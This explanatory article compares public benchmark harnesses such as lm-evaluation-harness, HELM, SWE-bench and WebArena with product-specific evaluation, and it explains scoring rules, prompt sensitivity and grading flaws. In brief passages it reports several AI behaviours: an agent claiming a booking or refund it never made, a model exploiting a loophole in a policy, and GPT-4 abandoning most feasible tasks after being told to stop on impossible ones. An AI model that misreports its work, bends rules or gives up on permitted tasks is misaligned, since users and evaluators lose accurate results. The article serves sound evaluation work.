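# General benchmark harnesses for AI models and agents compared with evaluation of a specific application

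## What the two kinds of evaluation are for

An AI evaluation tests how well an AI system does by giving it an input and applying a scoring rule to the result. The scores published with most new language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually public, with a scoring rule. Developers run the same benchmarks so that others can compare their systems. SWE-bench, WebArena, τ-bench and GAIA are well-known benchmarks for AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as producing text. Programs such as lm-evaluation-harness and HELM run benchmarks on many models and collect the scores.

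A company that builds a product on one of these models needs application-level evaluation, which tests whether that product, as configured, does its own work for its own users under its own rules. Both kinds of evaluation feed inputs to a system and grade the outputs, but a model's top rank on a public benchmark doesn't guarantee that it will make the better customer-service assistant.

### From model to product

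A hypothetical retailer wants an assistant to handle refunds, an ordinary task. It has a written refund policy, a database of orders, and a tool that returns money to a customer's card.

The retailer's assistant is built on a language model, which takes text in and produces text out. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and can only request the use of a tool. If the model writes a request to refund $40 on an order, ordinary code has to read the request and carry it out. This code is part of the scaffold, along with the model's instructions, the descriptions of its tools, any stored memory, and the loop that calls the model again with each new result. The model and scaffold together make an agent. The product is the agent as the retailer ships it, with a specific model version,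 prompt and policy text, a connection to a specific database, a cap on what the payment tool will accept, and a way to hand the customer over to staff.

Hugging Face notes that two products on the same model can feel completely different because their scaffolds make different choices. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven systems, nearly all of them coding agents. The smallest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent's, is roughly 100 lines: a loop, one tool, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its published results on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The results come from different models and dates, so they can't be used to rank the scaffolds, but they do suggest that a team can get a respectable benchmark score without most of what fills a production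 scaffold. Barbaste and colleagues say this includes safety, recovery from errors and cost management, which are a good part of the product for a retailer whose software moves money.

### What a test consists of

The vocabulary of agent testing is fairly settled, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines most of it. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. One task for the refund assistant might be to respond to a customer who writes that a kettle bought three weeks ago leaks; success would mean issuing one refund, for the right amount, on the right order. The *environment* is whatever the agent can read and change while it works, which here would be a copy of the order database and a simulated payment tool. The *trajectory* is the full record of the attempt, including every message, tool call and result. A *grader* determines whether the attempt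 passes. It can be code, a person, or another language model, called a judge model. The *score* summarizes the grader's results, most simply as the share of tasks passed. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators often run each task several times.

What an agent writes may not match what it has done. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a refund assistant can promise a refund that it never issues, or issue one without telling the customer.

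Anthropic also sketches its own refund task, which uses several graders. Code checks that the support ticket is resolved and the refund processed. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns. A judge model then decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. Each of these conditions is a choice, and another shop might allow refunds of up to $500 or care much more about fraud than about empathy.

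Such choices can determine whether good work passes. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 handled a flight booking by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the task as written, though Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. An actual airline might well have judged it a failure too.

### Two meanings of "harness"

The word "harness" causes much confusion in this literature. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces it from the straps that tie a horse to a cart, through the "test harness" of software engineering (the scripts and stand-in components that run code under controlled conditions), to the "evaluation harness" of machine learning and then the "agent harness", the layer that turns a model into an agent. The last two are easy to confuse because both involve running an agent. Barbaste and colleagues describe them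 as the "same word, opposite direction of wrapping". An evaluation harness wraps an agent to test it, while an agent harness wraps a model to make it act.

Macedo distinguishes an evaluation harness from an agent by their loops. The evaluation harness loops over tasks, running the refund assistant on one customer's case after another and collecting the grades. Within each task, the agent runs its own loop, in which it looks up the order, reads the policy and picks its next step based on what it has just found. The evaluation harness only observes the outcome of that inner loop.

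*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that writers increasingly prefer "agent harness" to the older "scaffold" but have not agreed on a definition. Some use both words, with "scaffold" meaning what a developer assembles beforehand and "harness" meaning the code that runs it. The same paper finds that the two overlap in practice because the running system keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents.

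From here on, "harness" means only the evaluation harness, the software that feeds tasks to a model or agent, collects the outputs and scores them in a fixed way. "Scaffold" means the layer around the model, whatever a source calls it. Without this distinction, "a better harness raised the score" could mean either that the product improved or that somebody changed the test.

### Software, benchmark, leaderboard, product

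A published score usually involves three things: the software that ran the test, the benchmark that supplied the tasks and scoring rule, and the leaderboard that ranks the results. The product a buyer has in mind is separate from all three.

The history of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that the AI company Hugging Face opened in 2023, shows how separate the two kinds of evaluation are. In its later form, it ranked models on six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of hard exam-style questions. It ran on lm-evaluation-harness, as the software's project page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, still states. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard after evaluating more than 11,000 models, according to its *OpenEvals* page, but the software is still updated and anyone can still run the six benchmarks. Because the leaderboard ranked models, a retailer could have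 used it to find candidate models for its assistant, but would not have found results for the assistant itself.

Of the six systems named at the start, lm-evaluation-harness comes closest to being only software. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, its developers Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call it an orchestration library, meant to run any benchmark on any model reliably. They hold firm views on how to run a given test but deliberately take no position on which tests matter. The package comes with more than 60 academic benchmarks, and users can add their own.

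HELM, from Stanford University, combines software for running evaluations with a selection of what to evaluate. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) mapped the uses people might have for a language model and the qualities they might want from it, then chose 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of measurement and listed what they had left out. HELM also has leaderboards. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, in force since 1 June 2026, volunteers keep the code available, but nobody adds new evaluations to the leaderboards.

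The other four are benchmarks, each with its own tasks, grader and need for an environment in which the agent can act. SWE-bench gives an agent a reported issue from a real software project and runs the project's tests on its fix. WebArena's tasks take place in a web browser. In τ-bench, the agent has to help a customer of a shop or an airline, played by a language model, which makes it the closest of the six to the refund assistant. GAIA tests whether a general-purpose assistant can answer questions that require tools.

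There are also leaderboards for agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers nine benchmarks in four areas, including customer service, and lists the scaffold separately from the model. Each entry is closer to a product than a model alone is, but none of it is based on the retailer's policy or orders.

### Two questions

The developer of a model wants to know whether it is more capable than its predecessor or a rival's model. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) call this model evaluation and treat it as a scientific question about which changes to the training data or architecture improve accuracy. Their other category, downstream evaluation, addresses an engineering question and informs a purchase by helping a buyer choose which model or agent to use in a particular application. A retailer with such an application faces a similar decision at every update,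 when it must decide whether to ship the new version.

A fair comparison requires testing models under the same conditions, but before HELM, models often had not been tested on the same tasks. Liang and colleagues found that 30 prominent models had each been evaluated, on average, on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and some had no test in common. They raised the average to 96.0% by running all the models themselves under the same conditions, with simple, generic prompts. They wrote that they were testing "the language model, not a scenario-specific system", and warned that a model that did poorly under their conditions might do well under others. A fair comparison of models has to hold constant the prompt, tools and rules that a product team adjusts to suit one job.

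A retailer evaluating a system that handles refunds often compares it with last week's version or with the staff who handle refunds now. A more capable model can make a version unfit to ship if it bends the retailer's policy more readily for upset customers, while a weaker, cheaper model may do the job well. *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), from OpenAI, which sells models to businesses, makes a similar distinction. The company's researchers use "frontier evals" to improve the models, and its product teams have built dozens of "contextual evals", each for one product or internal workflow, because frontier evals cannot reveal everything that matters in a specific business setting.

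Benchmarks can still be useful to a buyer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, partly for companies that deploy AI. NIST says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, but that they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. A buyer could use them to draw up a shortlist of models, for example.

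Kapoor and colleagues think researchers have good reason to leave dollar prices out of model evaluation, because prices fall over time, which would spoil comparisons with older results, and because large developers get economies of scale. But a buyer needs those prices, and substitutes for them can mislead. When the French developer Mistral released a new model in 2024, it published a chart that used "active parameters", the portion of a model used to process each piece of text, as a stand-in for cost. On that chart, its earlier Mixtral 8x7B looked about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one hosting company was charging twice as much for Mixtral.

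Testing also costs money. Liang and colleagues spent $38,001 on commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time on open ones, which makes sense when one set of results serves a whole field. Agent benchmarks can be expensive even for a single system. One run of SWE-bench Multimodal, a variant of SWE-bench, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model, according to public leaderboard figures cited in *EarlyEval* (2026). A team tuning an agent repeats its tests after each change to the prompt, the scaffold or the model. If the retailer used this benchmark for those tests, it would pay for every run, and the results would only measure how well its assistant's model repairs software.

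The two kinds of test also become outdated in different ways. A benchmark is useful partly because it stays the same, which makes scores from different years comparable, and it becomes outdated when the best systems pass nearly everything. The retailer's tests have to change with the business. If the retailer cuts the return period from thirty days to fourteen, the kettle refund that used to be correct becomes an error, and keeping the old test is worse than having no test because it rewards that error.

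In their typical forms, the two kinds of evaluation compare like this:

| | General benchmark | Application-level evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A model, or a model in a standard scaffold | One version of one product, with its prompt, policy, data and tools |
| Source of tasks | A public set, the same for every system | The product's own users, rules and past failures, plus rare cases that would be costly to get wrong |
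| Grader | One fixed rule for all systems | Checks that fit the job, often with a judge model and the company's own experts |
| Costs counted | Often none, or stand-ins such as model size; some agent leaderboards add dollars | Price per case handled, staff time, the cost of mistakes |
| Lifespan | Frozen for comparability, until scores near the ceiling or upkeep ends | Changes with the policy, the users and the product |
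| Decision served | Which model is more capable? | Should we ship this version? |

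## How lm-evaluation-harness and HELM score models

Models can phrase the same right answer to a benchmark question in different ways. Asked which term describes the body's ability to keep its normal state, one model may reply "homeostasis" and another may explain in two sentences that biologists call this homeostasis. A person would accept both, but lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval) and HELM mark thousands of replies at a time, so they need rules that software can apply. The choice of rule and prompt can change a model's score by twenty points or more.

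### Recognising a right answer

Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of evaluating language models. The best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, so the natural choice of grader is the same kind of system as the one being tested.

An evaluator can restrict the possible answers so that a mechanical check is enough, usually by turning the question into multiple choice. For some questions, the evaluator can instead match the reply against a known answer, or run tests if the answer is a program.

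Another approach measures how close the reply is to a reference answer. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences the two texts share, while newer ones use a judge model. Counting takes little compute and is repeatable, but it is crude. On two standard datasets of news summaries, Liang and colleagues found that automatic scores largely did not reflect the differences in quality they had observed between models.

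The remaining option is to have people read the replies. This is slow and expensive, and readers without expert training often misjudge things like factual accuracy.

Multiple choice is the most common of these solutions in the research literature, and the one lm-eval's developers have the most experience with. It produces an unambiguous score, but the task is rather artificial, because the retailer's refund assistant will never choose its reply from four options.

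### One question through lm-eval

Each test in lm-eval starts from a task file, a short list of settings in plain text. The file for ARC, a set of school science questions, contains the name of the dataset, the part to test on, a prompt template, the location of the right answer, the metric and a version number. The simplest ARC template has "Question:" followed by the question, then "Answer:" on a new line. lm-eval fills it in for every question.

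lm-eval can also put some solved questions, called few-shot examples, before the real one to show the model what form of answer to give. It takes them from a part of the dataset set aside for the purpose, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the training questions, or the validation questions if there are no training questions. If the dataset has neither, it uses the test questions, leaving out the one being asked. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, evaluators usually give five examples.

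lm-eval then sends the model one of three kinds of request. It can ask for the likelihood of a given answer, for the likelihood of a whole text, or for newly generated text up to some stopping point.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. lm-eval can therefore attach "Homeostasis" to the end of the prompt and read off the probability of each of its tokens, without the model writing anything. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

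log P(answer | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

lm-eval does the same for the other choices, "Anabolism", "Catabolism" and "Tolerance", and takes the answer with the highest total as the model's choice. If that is the right answer, the model gets the point.

Logarithms of probabilities are negative or zero, so each extra token can only lower the total. The rule therefore tends to favour short answers. To correct for this, lm-eval can divide each total by the length of the answer in bytes (in plain English text, one byte is one character) and choose the answer with the highest value of

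log P(answer | prompt) ÷ length in bytes

The two rules can disagree about the same model on the same question:

| | Log-probability | Length | Log-probability per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | −2.0 | 4 bytes | −0.5 |
| Long answer | −4.0 | 20 bytes | −0.2 |

The short answer wins under the first rule because its probability is about 13.5%, against 1.8% for the long answer. When log-likelihood is divided by length in bytes, the long answer wins. lm-eval reports the two results as "acc" and "acc_norm", so readers can't tell which one a paper's "accuracy" refers to unless the paper specifies it.

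Another correction divides the answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. This is simple, but models split text into tokens differently, so the score depends partly on the tokenizer. A less common method takes the answer's log-probability given the question and subtracts its log-probability without the question, which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability.

A likelihood score can give credit for an answer that the model would not have written. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a model that scores a point because it ranks the right letter above the other three, even though its most likely next word overall is "Zygote", which is what a product's user would have seen. Research that Biderman and colleagues cite found that likelihood-based multiple-choice tests don't agree with multiple-choice tests in which the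 model writes out its choice.

They still consider likelihoods useful for small models and for base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Such a model may rank answers sensibly long before it can write a usable reply. This matters less to a company choosing a model for customer service, because the company will be using the model's replies.

### Whole texts and free answers

For the second kind of request, rolling likelihood, lm-eval gives the model an existing document with no question and measures how well the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The result is usually summarized as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, where lower is better. Because models divide text into tokens differently, lm-eval also reports bits per byte, which allows a fairer comparison.

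If a document has 4,500 tokens and the model can take only 2,048 at a time, lm-eval cuts it into three pieces. The first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because little or nothing comes before them, which puts models with short context windows at a disadvantage. Overlapping the pieces would reduce the problem but require more computation, and lm-eval's developers decided against it.

Liang and colleagues found that, across model families, a model's bits per byte on the Pile, a large collection of text, was a poor predictor of its accuracy on tasks. Some of the models had trained on the Pile and others had not, which makes the comparison less reliable.

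Free generation is closest to how a product uses a model. The model writes until it reaches a stopping point, and lm-eval then extracts the answer, usually by searching for a pattern such as a number after certain words. The score depends on the settings that control randomness in the model's output and on how the model phrases its answer, since a correct answer that doesn't match the pattern gets no credit.

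*Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face re-scored 3,751 submissions to its Open LLM Leaderboard in February 2025, after finding that the software had rejected correct answers to MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, because of their formatting. The average MATH-Hard score rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Anyone who had chosen a model by its original rank had therefore relied partly on a measure of formatting.

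### Averages and error bars

The last step combines the results for individual questions into one number, usually the share of correct answers. MMLU's 57 subjects have different numbers of questions, so averaging over all questions gives a different result from averaging the 57 subject scores. Biderman and colleagues put the difference at several percentage points. The official MMLU program averages over questions, but papers often don't mention which average they report.

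lm-eval also reports a standard error, which it estimates by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. After many such draws it measures how much the scores vary. For plain accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the result comes close to the textbook formula √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has only 164 of them. For a model that solves half, the standard error is 3.9 points and the 95% confidence interval extends nearly 8 points either way, so a two-point lead on HumanEval means very little.

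This error bar shows how much the score might change with other questions of the same kind. Measuring how much it would change if the same model answered the same questions again requires repeated runs. Biderman and colleagues reproduce results on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, in which single runs of several models suggest a very different ranking from confidence intervals over ten runs.

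The standard error doesn't cover the choice of prompt either, and there the differences can be much larger.

### One benchmark, several scores

To measure the effect of the prompt, Biderman and colleagues ran five open models on the harder part of ARC in two styles that researchers already used. In the "cloze" style, the model gets only the question, and lm-eval compares the likelihoods of the full answers. In the style of MMLU, the prompt lists the choices with letters, and lm-eval compares the likelihoods of the letters. The models are old now, but the results show how much can depend on the format:

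| Model | Cloze style | MMLU style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mixtral gained almost 25 points from the lettered format, while GPT-NeoX fell to about the level of guessing among four choices. The 95% confidence intervals are under three points either way. On the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX dropped from 72.4% to 26.5%. Biderman and colleagues concluded from its outputs that it was failing to follow the lettered format. They add that if this format had become standard earlier, researchers might well have blamed the model's training data and spent a long time fixing the wrong problem.

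The five models in this table rank in the same order in both formats, except that GPT-NeoX and Falcon swap places by less than the margin of error. But the gaps between models change with the format. Mixtral leads GPT-NeoX by 19 points in one and 55 in the other.

Other comparisons did change the order. Soon after the Open LLM Leaderboard opened in 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA, then the leaderboard's top model, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face investigated and found three programs in use for the same test. The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. HELM checked whether the model would produce the correct letter. The January 2023 version of lm-eval compared the probabilities of the full answers, each with its letter in front.

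| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B ranked first under lm-eval and third under both HELM and the original MMLU code. The prompts also differed slightly. For example, lm-eval left out an opening line about the subject. HELM and the original code produced nearly the same scores despite some differences in wording, which suggests that lm-eval's scores differed mostly because it scored full answers rather than letters. lm-eval's contributors then changed its MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

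In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found that even minor changes to popular multiple-choice benchmarks, such as reordering the answer choices, moved models by up to eight leaderboard positions.

To choose the standard version of a task, lm-eval's developers first follow whatever procedure the companies that train models agree on. Failing that, they use a clear official implementation, then the usual practice among evaluators, and finally their own preference among the common versions. They put the companies' procedure first partly because many of these companies don't let outsiders test their models in the form their papers describe, so anyone who wants a comparison has to copy their method. The default prompt is therefore a convention and may not suit a particular model.

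### HELM's scenarios, adaptations and metrics

Liang and colleagues divide an evaluation into three choices. A *scenario* is something a person might want done, specified by task, domain and language. One of their examples is answering questions about doctors' clinical notes in English. In the software, a scenario is a list of inputs with reference answers. *Adaptation* is the procedure that turns a general model into a system that can attempt the scenario. In 2022 this meant a prompt with five solved examples. A *metric* measures one quality of the results.

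Liang and colleagues started from a map of possible uses, whereas earlier collections of benchmarks mostly started from existing datasets. Starting from a map makes gaps in coverage easier to see. Their 16 core scenarios cover six kinds of task: question answering (nine of the 16), searching for passages, summarising, judging sentiment, detecting toxic comments and miscellaneous classification. They left interactive tasks such as dialogue to separate work, so the core set doesn't cover a conversation about a refund.

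The seven groups of metrics are:

- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time
- robustness, meaning accuracy when the input contains things like typing errors
- fairness, which includes accuracy when the wording changes to another dialect
- bias in the generated text
- toxicity in the generated text
- efficiency.

The first version of HELM covered 30 models from 12 organisations and measured 98 of the 112 possible pairings of its 16 scenarios with its 7 metrics.

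The extra metrics revealed failures that accuracy alone would have hidden. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, came third in accuracy on questions about books and film scripts, with 72.6%. Small changes to the text lowered its score to 38.9%. That drop would matter to a company whose customers type on their phones.

A model that ranks first overall in HELM can still do poorly in a particular scenario. In 2022, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the best overall accuracy, but it scored only 40.8% at classifying which papers belong in a systematic review, while several other models reached 97.5%. A research team that chose a model for that task by overall accuracy would have chosen badly, and could have avoided the mistake by checking HELM's detailed results.

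HELM compares models rather than finished systems, so it has to use the same adaptation for every model. Liang and colleagues also kept the prompts simple to encourage models that respond well to ordinary language, without "model-specific incantations".

The same prompt may not be equally fair to every model. Meta's OPT-175B scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when HELM presented each possible answer in a separate prompt without examples. When HELM listed all the answers together after five examples, the score dropped to 30.2%, close to guessing. Both the number of examples and the layout changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the layout alone. Liang and colleagues found that the best method differed between models within the same scenario, which they call a fundamental challenge for fair standardisation.

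Two years later, HELM's developers had to change the prompt for some models. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested models on all 57 subjects with the same five examples per subject. They required each model to write the letter of its answer, because many companies' interfaces, including the one for Anthropic's Claude 3, did not return token probabilities. Claude 2 accepted only prompts in Anthropic's conversation format. Claude 3 kept answering in full sentences, so Mai and Liang added an instruction to reply with a single letter.

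They were motivated partly by how developers reported their own models' scores. When Google compared Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, it used a special prompting method for Gemini Ultra and the usual five examples for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with the special method and 83.7% with the usual five examples.

Mai and Liang compared their HELM results for 25 models with the developers' published figures. All eight closed models scored lower on HELM, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Of the 17 open models, 16 scored within two points of the published figure, some above it and some below. Developers of closed models may have chosen prompts that raised their models' scores, or HELM's generic prompt may have suited those models badly, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. A buyer who compares a developer's figure for one model with HELM's figure for another could be off by five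 points, even before considering the product.

### Where the projects stand in 2026

lm-eval is still in active development. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, describe version 0.4.12, which the project released on 11 May. It adds connections to more systems for running models and a long list of corrections to existing tests. The code that prepared GPQA's questions had been corrupting answers that contained brackets. In RACE, a test of reading comprehension, the prompt had been dropping the body of the question. Faults like these can go unnoticed for a long time because the program still returns a score.

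The release also prevents lm-eval from running likelihood tests with a model's thinking mode switched on, a combination that used to fail silently. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but likelihood scoring doesn't let them generate any text. Because many commercial interfaces don't provide probabilities, likelihood scoring is now mainly a tool for open models.

The next version, 0.5, is available as a developer preview on the project's page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, and some details may change before the stable release. It names the common prompt styles, including "mcqa" for lettered choices, "cloze", and "generate" for free text. A user can switch between them by changing one word in the command, which makes it easy to repeat the kind of comparison that Biderman and colleagues ran on ARC. According to the *Migration Guide* from EleutherAI, the non-profit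 lab behind lm-eval, a single component called a scorer now filters the model's output, scores it, reduces the results and combines them into the final figure. Existing task files continue to work.

HELM grew well beyond its original 16 scenarios before development stopped. *HELM Lite* (2023), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), was a smaller successor to the first leaderboard and used only five of MMLU's 57 subjects to save effort. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) added a leaderboard with seven Arabic-language benchmarks. CRFM's project documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, also lists leaderboards for medicine and finance, and versions for images and audio. The framework now includes newer tests such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions.

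Stanford CRFM released the latest version of HELM, *crfm-helm 0.5.16* (2026), on 30 April, a month before HELM went into maintenance mode. Under HELM's policy, volunteers may still add well-known models and scenarios to the code and fix serious bugs, but they will not add features. According to the policy, scenarios may stop working as companies withdraw models or change their interfaces, and users should test anything they plan to rely on. A team can still use HELM to run its own comparison, but the public leaderboards will become less and less informative about the models on sale.

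The Open LLM Leaderboard had two versions. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the first became too easy, with models reaching the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and that some newer models showed signs of contamination, meaning that their training data included benchmark questions. The second version used harder tests. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced in a post on Hugging Face that the leaderboard had retired and recommended a range of community leaderboards instead. Hugging Face's evaluation team now offers its own testing software, lighteval, and a guidebook, and helps other people set up leaderboards.

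## How SWE-bench, WebArena, τ-bench and GAIA score agents

SWE-bench, WebArena and τ-bench mostly check the code, website or database that an agent leaves behind, rather than the agent's account of what it did. GAIA checks only a short final answer, but its questions are hard to answer without doing the work.

All four benchmarks appeared between July 2023 and June 2024, when the best models failed many or most of the tasks. Scores have since risen a great deal, and each now has at least one successor.

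### SWE-bench: repairing software

Many developers keep open-source code on the website GitHub, where users report problems as "issues" and developers submit changes as "pull requests". For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without each change and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

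One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue is that Django's login function, `authenticate()`, queries the database even when it receives no username. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of Django's code from before the fix. It has to find the function among thousands of files and edit it. The fix that Django accepted, which the agent doesn't see, adds two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

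The grader applies the agent's edits to a fresh copy of the code and runs two groups of tests, which the agent hasn't seen either. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass on Django's own fix. The regression tests passed before the fix and should still pass after it. If the agent had made `authenticate()` always return nothing, it would have removed the unwanted query but also stopped everyone from logging in. Regression tests exist to catch that kind of damage. The agent's code may look different from Django's, but it gets the point only if every test in both groups passes.

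The average issue is 195 words long and belongs to a project with 438,000 lines of code, far more than a model could read at once in 2023. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used a search program to choose files to show each model, and the model wrote its edits in one attempt, without running any code. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. More than half of its edits were too malformed for the grader to apply. Given exactly the files that the original developer had changed, it still solved only 4.8%. There was no human score for comparison, although a developer had already solved every task.

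Current agents search the code themselves, run it, and correct their mistakes before they submit. Some of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions, and others had tests that rejected good solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In it, OpenAI also announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores because of faulty tests and contamination.

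The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small, so a score of 80.9% does not mean that a model can do most of a software engineer's job. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) analysed the tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI. The reviewers had estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three of the 500. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from Django. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

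OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI made harder on purpose. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, left out every fix of ten lines or fewer. The average fix changes 107 lines in four files. The 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects in several programming languages and fall into three sets:

- 731 public tasks, which anyone can run
- 858 held-out tasks from other open-source projects, which Scale AI keeps private so that it can later check whether models have adapted to the public ones
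- 276 commercial tasks from the private code of start-ups, for which it publishes only the scores.

The open-source projects all use licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Deng and colleagues hoped this would discourage companies from training on the projects' code.

They also supplemented the agent's problem description with requirements written by people and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests will call. Without those names, a good solution could fail because its new function had a different name. This makes the grading fairer, but few real bug reports come with such a specification.

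At first, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the commercial ones. GPT-5 solved 41.8% and 15.7%. Scores may be lower on the commercial tasks because the models saw some of the public code in training or because the start-ups' code is harder to work on, but the two sets differ in too many ways to tell.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later ran the public tasks with the same plain scaffold for every model. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. The developers, using scaffolds of their choice, reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. A buyer choosing the higher-scoring model would therefore pick Claude Opus 4.6 from CAIS's results but GPT-5.4 from the developers' results.

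### WebArena: using a website

Browser agents are hard to test on the live web because sites change and many block bots, so Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built their own sites for *WebArena*. After reviewing about 200 examples from their browser histories, they chose four kinds of site: an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a store's administration pages. They added a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. The sites use data copied from real ones and run on the evaluator's own machines, and a script resets them to the same state between runs.

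In one of WebArena's 812 tasks, the agent has to post on a forum to ask "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent sees the current page's address and content, along with the open tabs. The content is provided as a screenshot, as code, or as a text outline in which every button and link has a number. The agent replies with a command to click, type, scroll or change tabs, such as `click [1582]`. For this task, it has to find the forum's New York section, open the form, write the post and submit it.

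The grader then looks up the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc", which is the New York section, and that its text contains "a car in NYC". A post that meets both conditions passes, regardless of how the agent created it or what other text it contains, even an insult.

Other tasks require the agent to find information, and WebArena has three ways of checking the answer. The strictest requires an exact match, for example with the name of the customer who has cancelled the most orders. The second requires certain words to appear somewhere in the answer, so an agent could pass by pasting in a whole customer list. For answers that people might phrase in many ways, such as a comparison of walking and driving times, a judge model checks whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. A few tasks are impossible, and the agent should answer "N/A", for example when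 it has to find a phone number that the shop's site doesn't give.

Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and it then gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing the instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%, the highest in the paper. Five computer science students, who tried one task from each of 170 templates, succeeded 78.24% of the time and took just under two minutes on average. Half of their failures came from misreading the request or leaving something out, so the human score isn't an upper limit for agents.

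Scores on the original WebArena have nearly reached it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites 61.7% for a specialised business agent about a year and a half after the launch. The highest score on Steel.dev's public *WebArena* leaderboard is 71.6%, for an agent called OpAgent.

A newer version of WebArena fixes the grading. *WebArena Verified* reviews all 812 tasks, rewrites ambiguous instructions and replaces the search for words with stricter comparisons suited to the type of answer expected, such as a date or a price. Agents must now report their answer in a fixed format with a status code. With one baseline agent, the changes reduced false negatives (successes marked as failures) by about 11%. According to the project page, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, grading no longer uses a judge model either. The "Hard" subset, for teams that can't run the full set,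 has 137 tasks in the paper and 258 on the project page, so scores on it should state which version was used.

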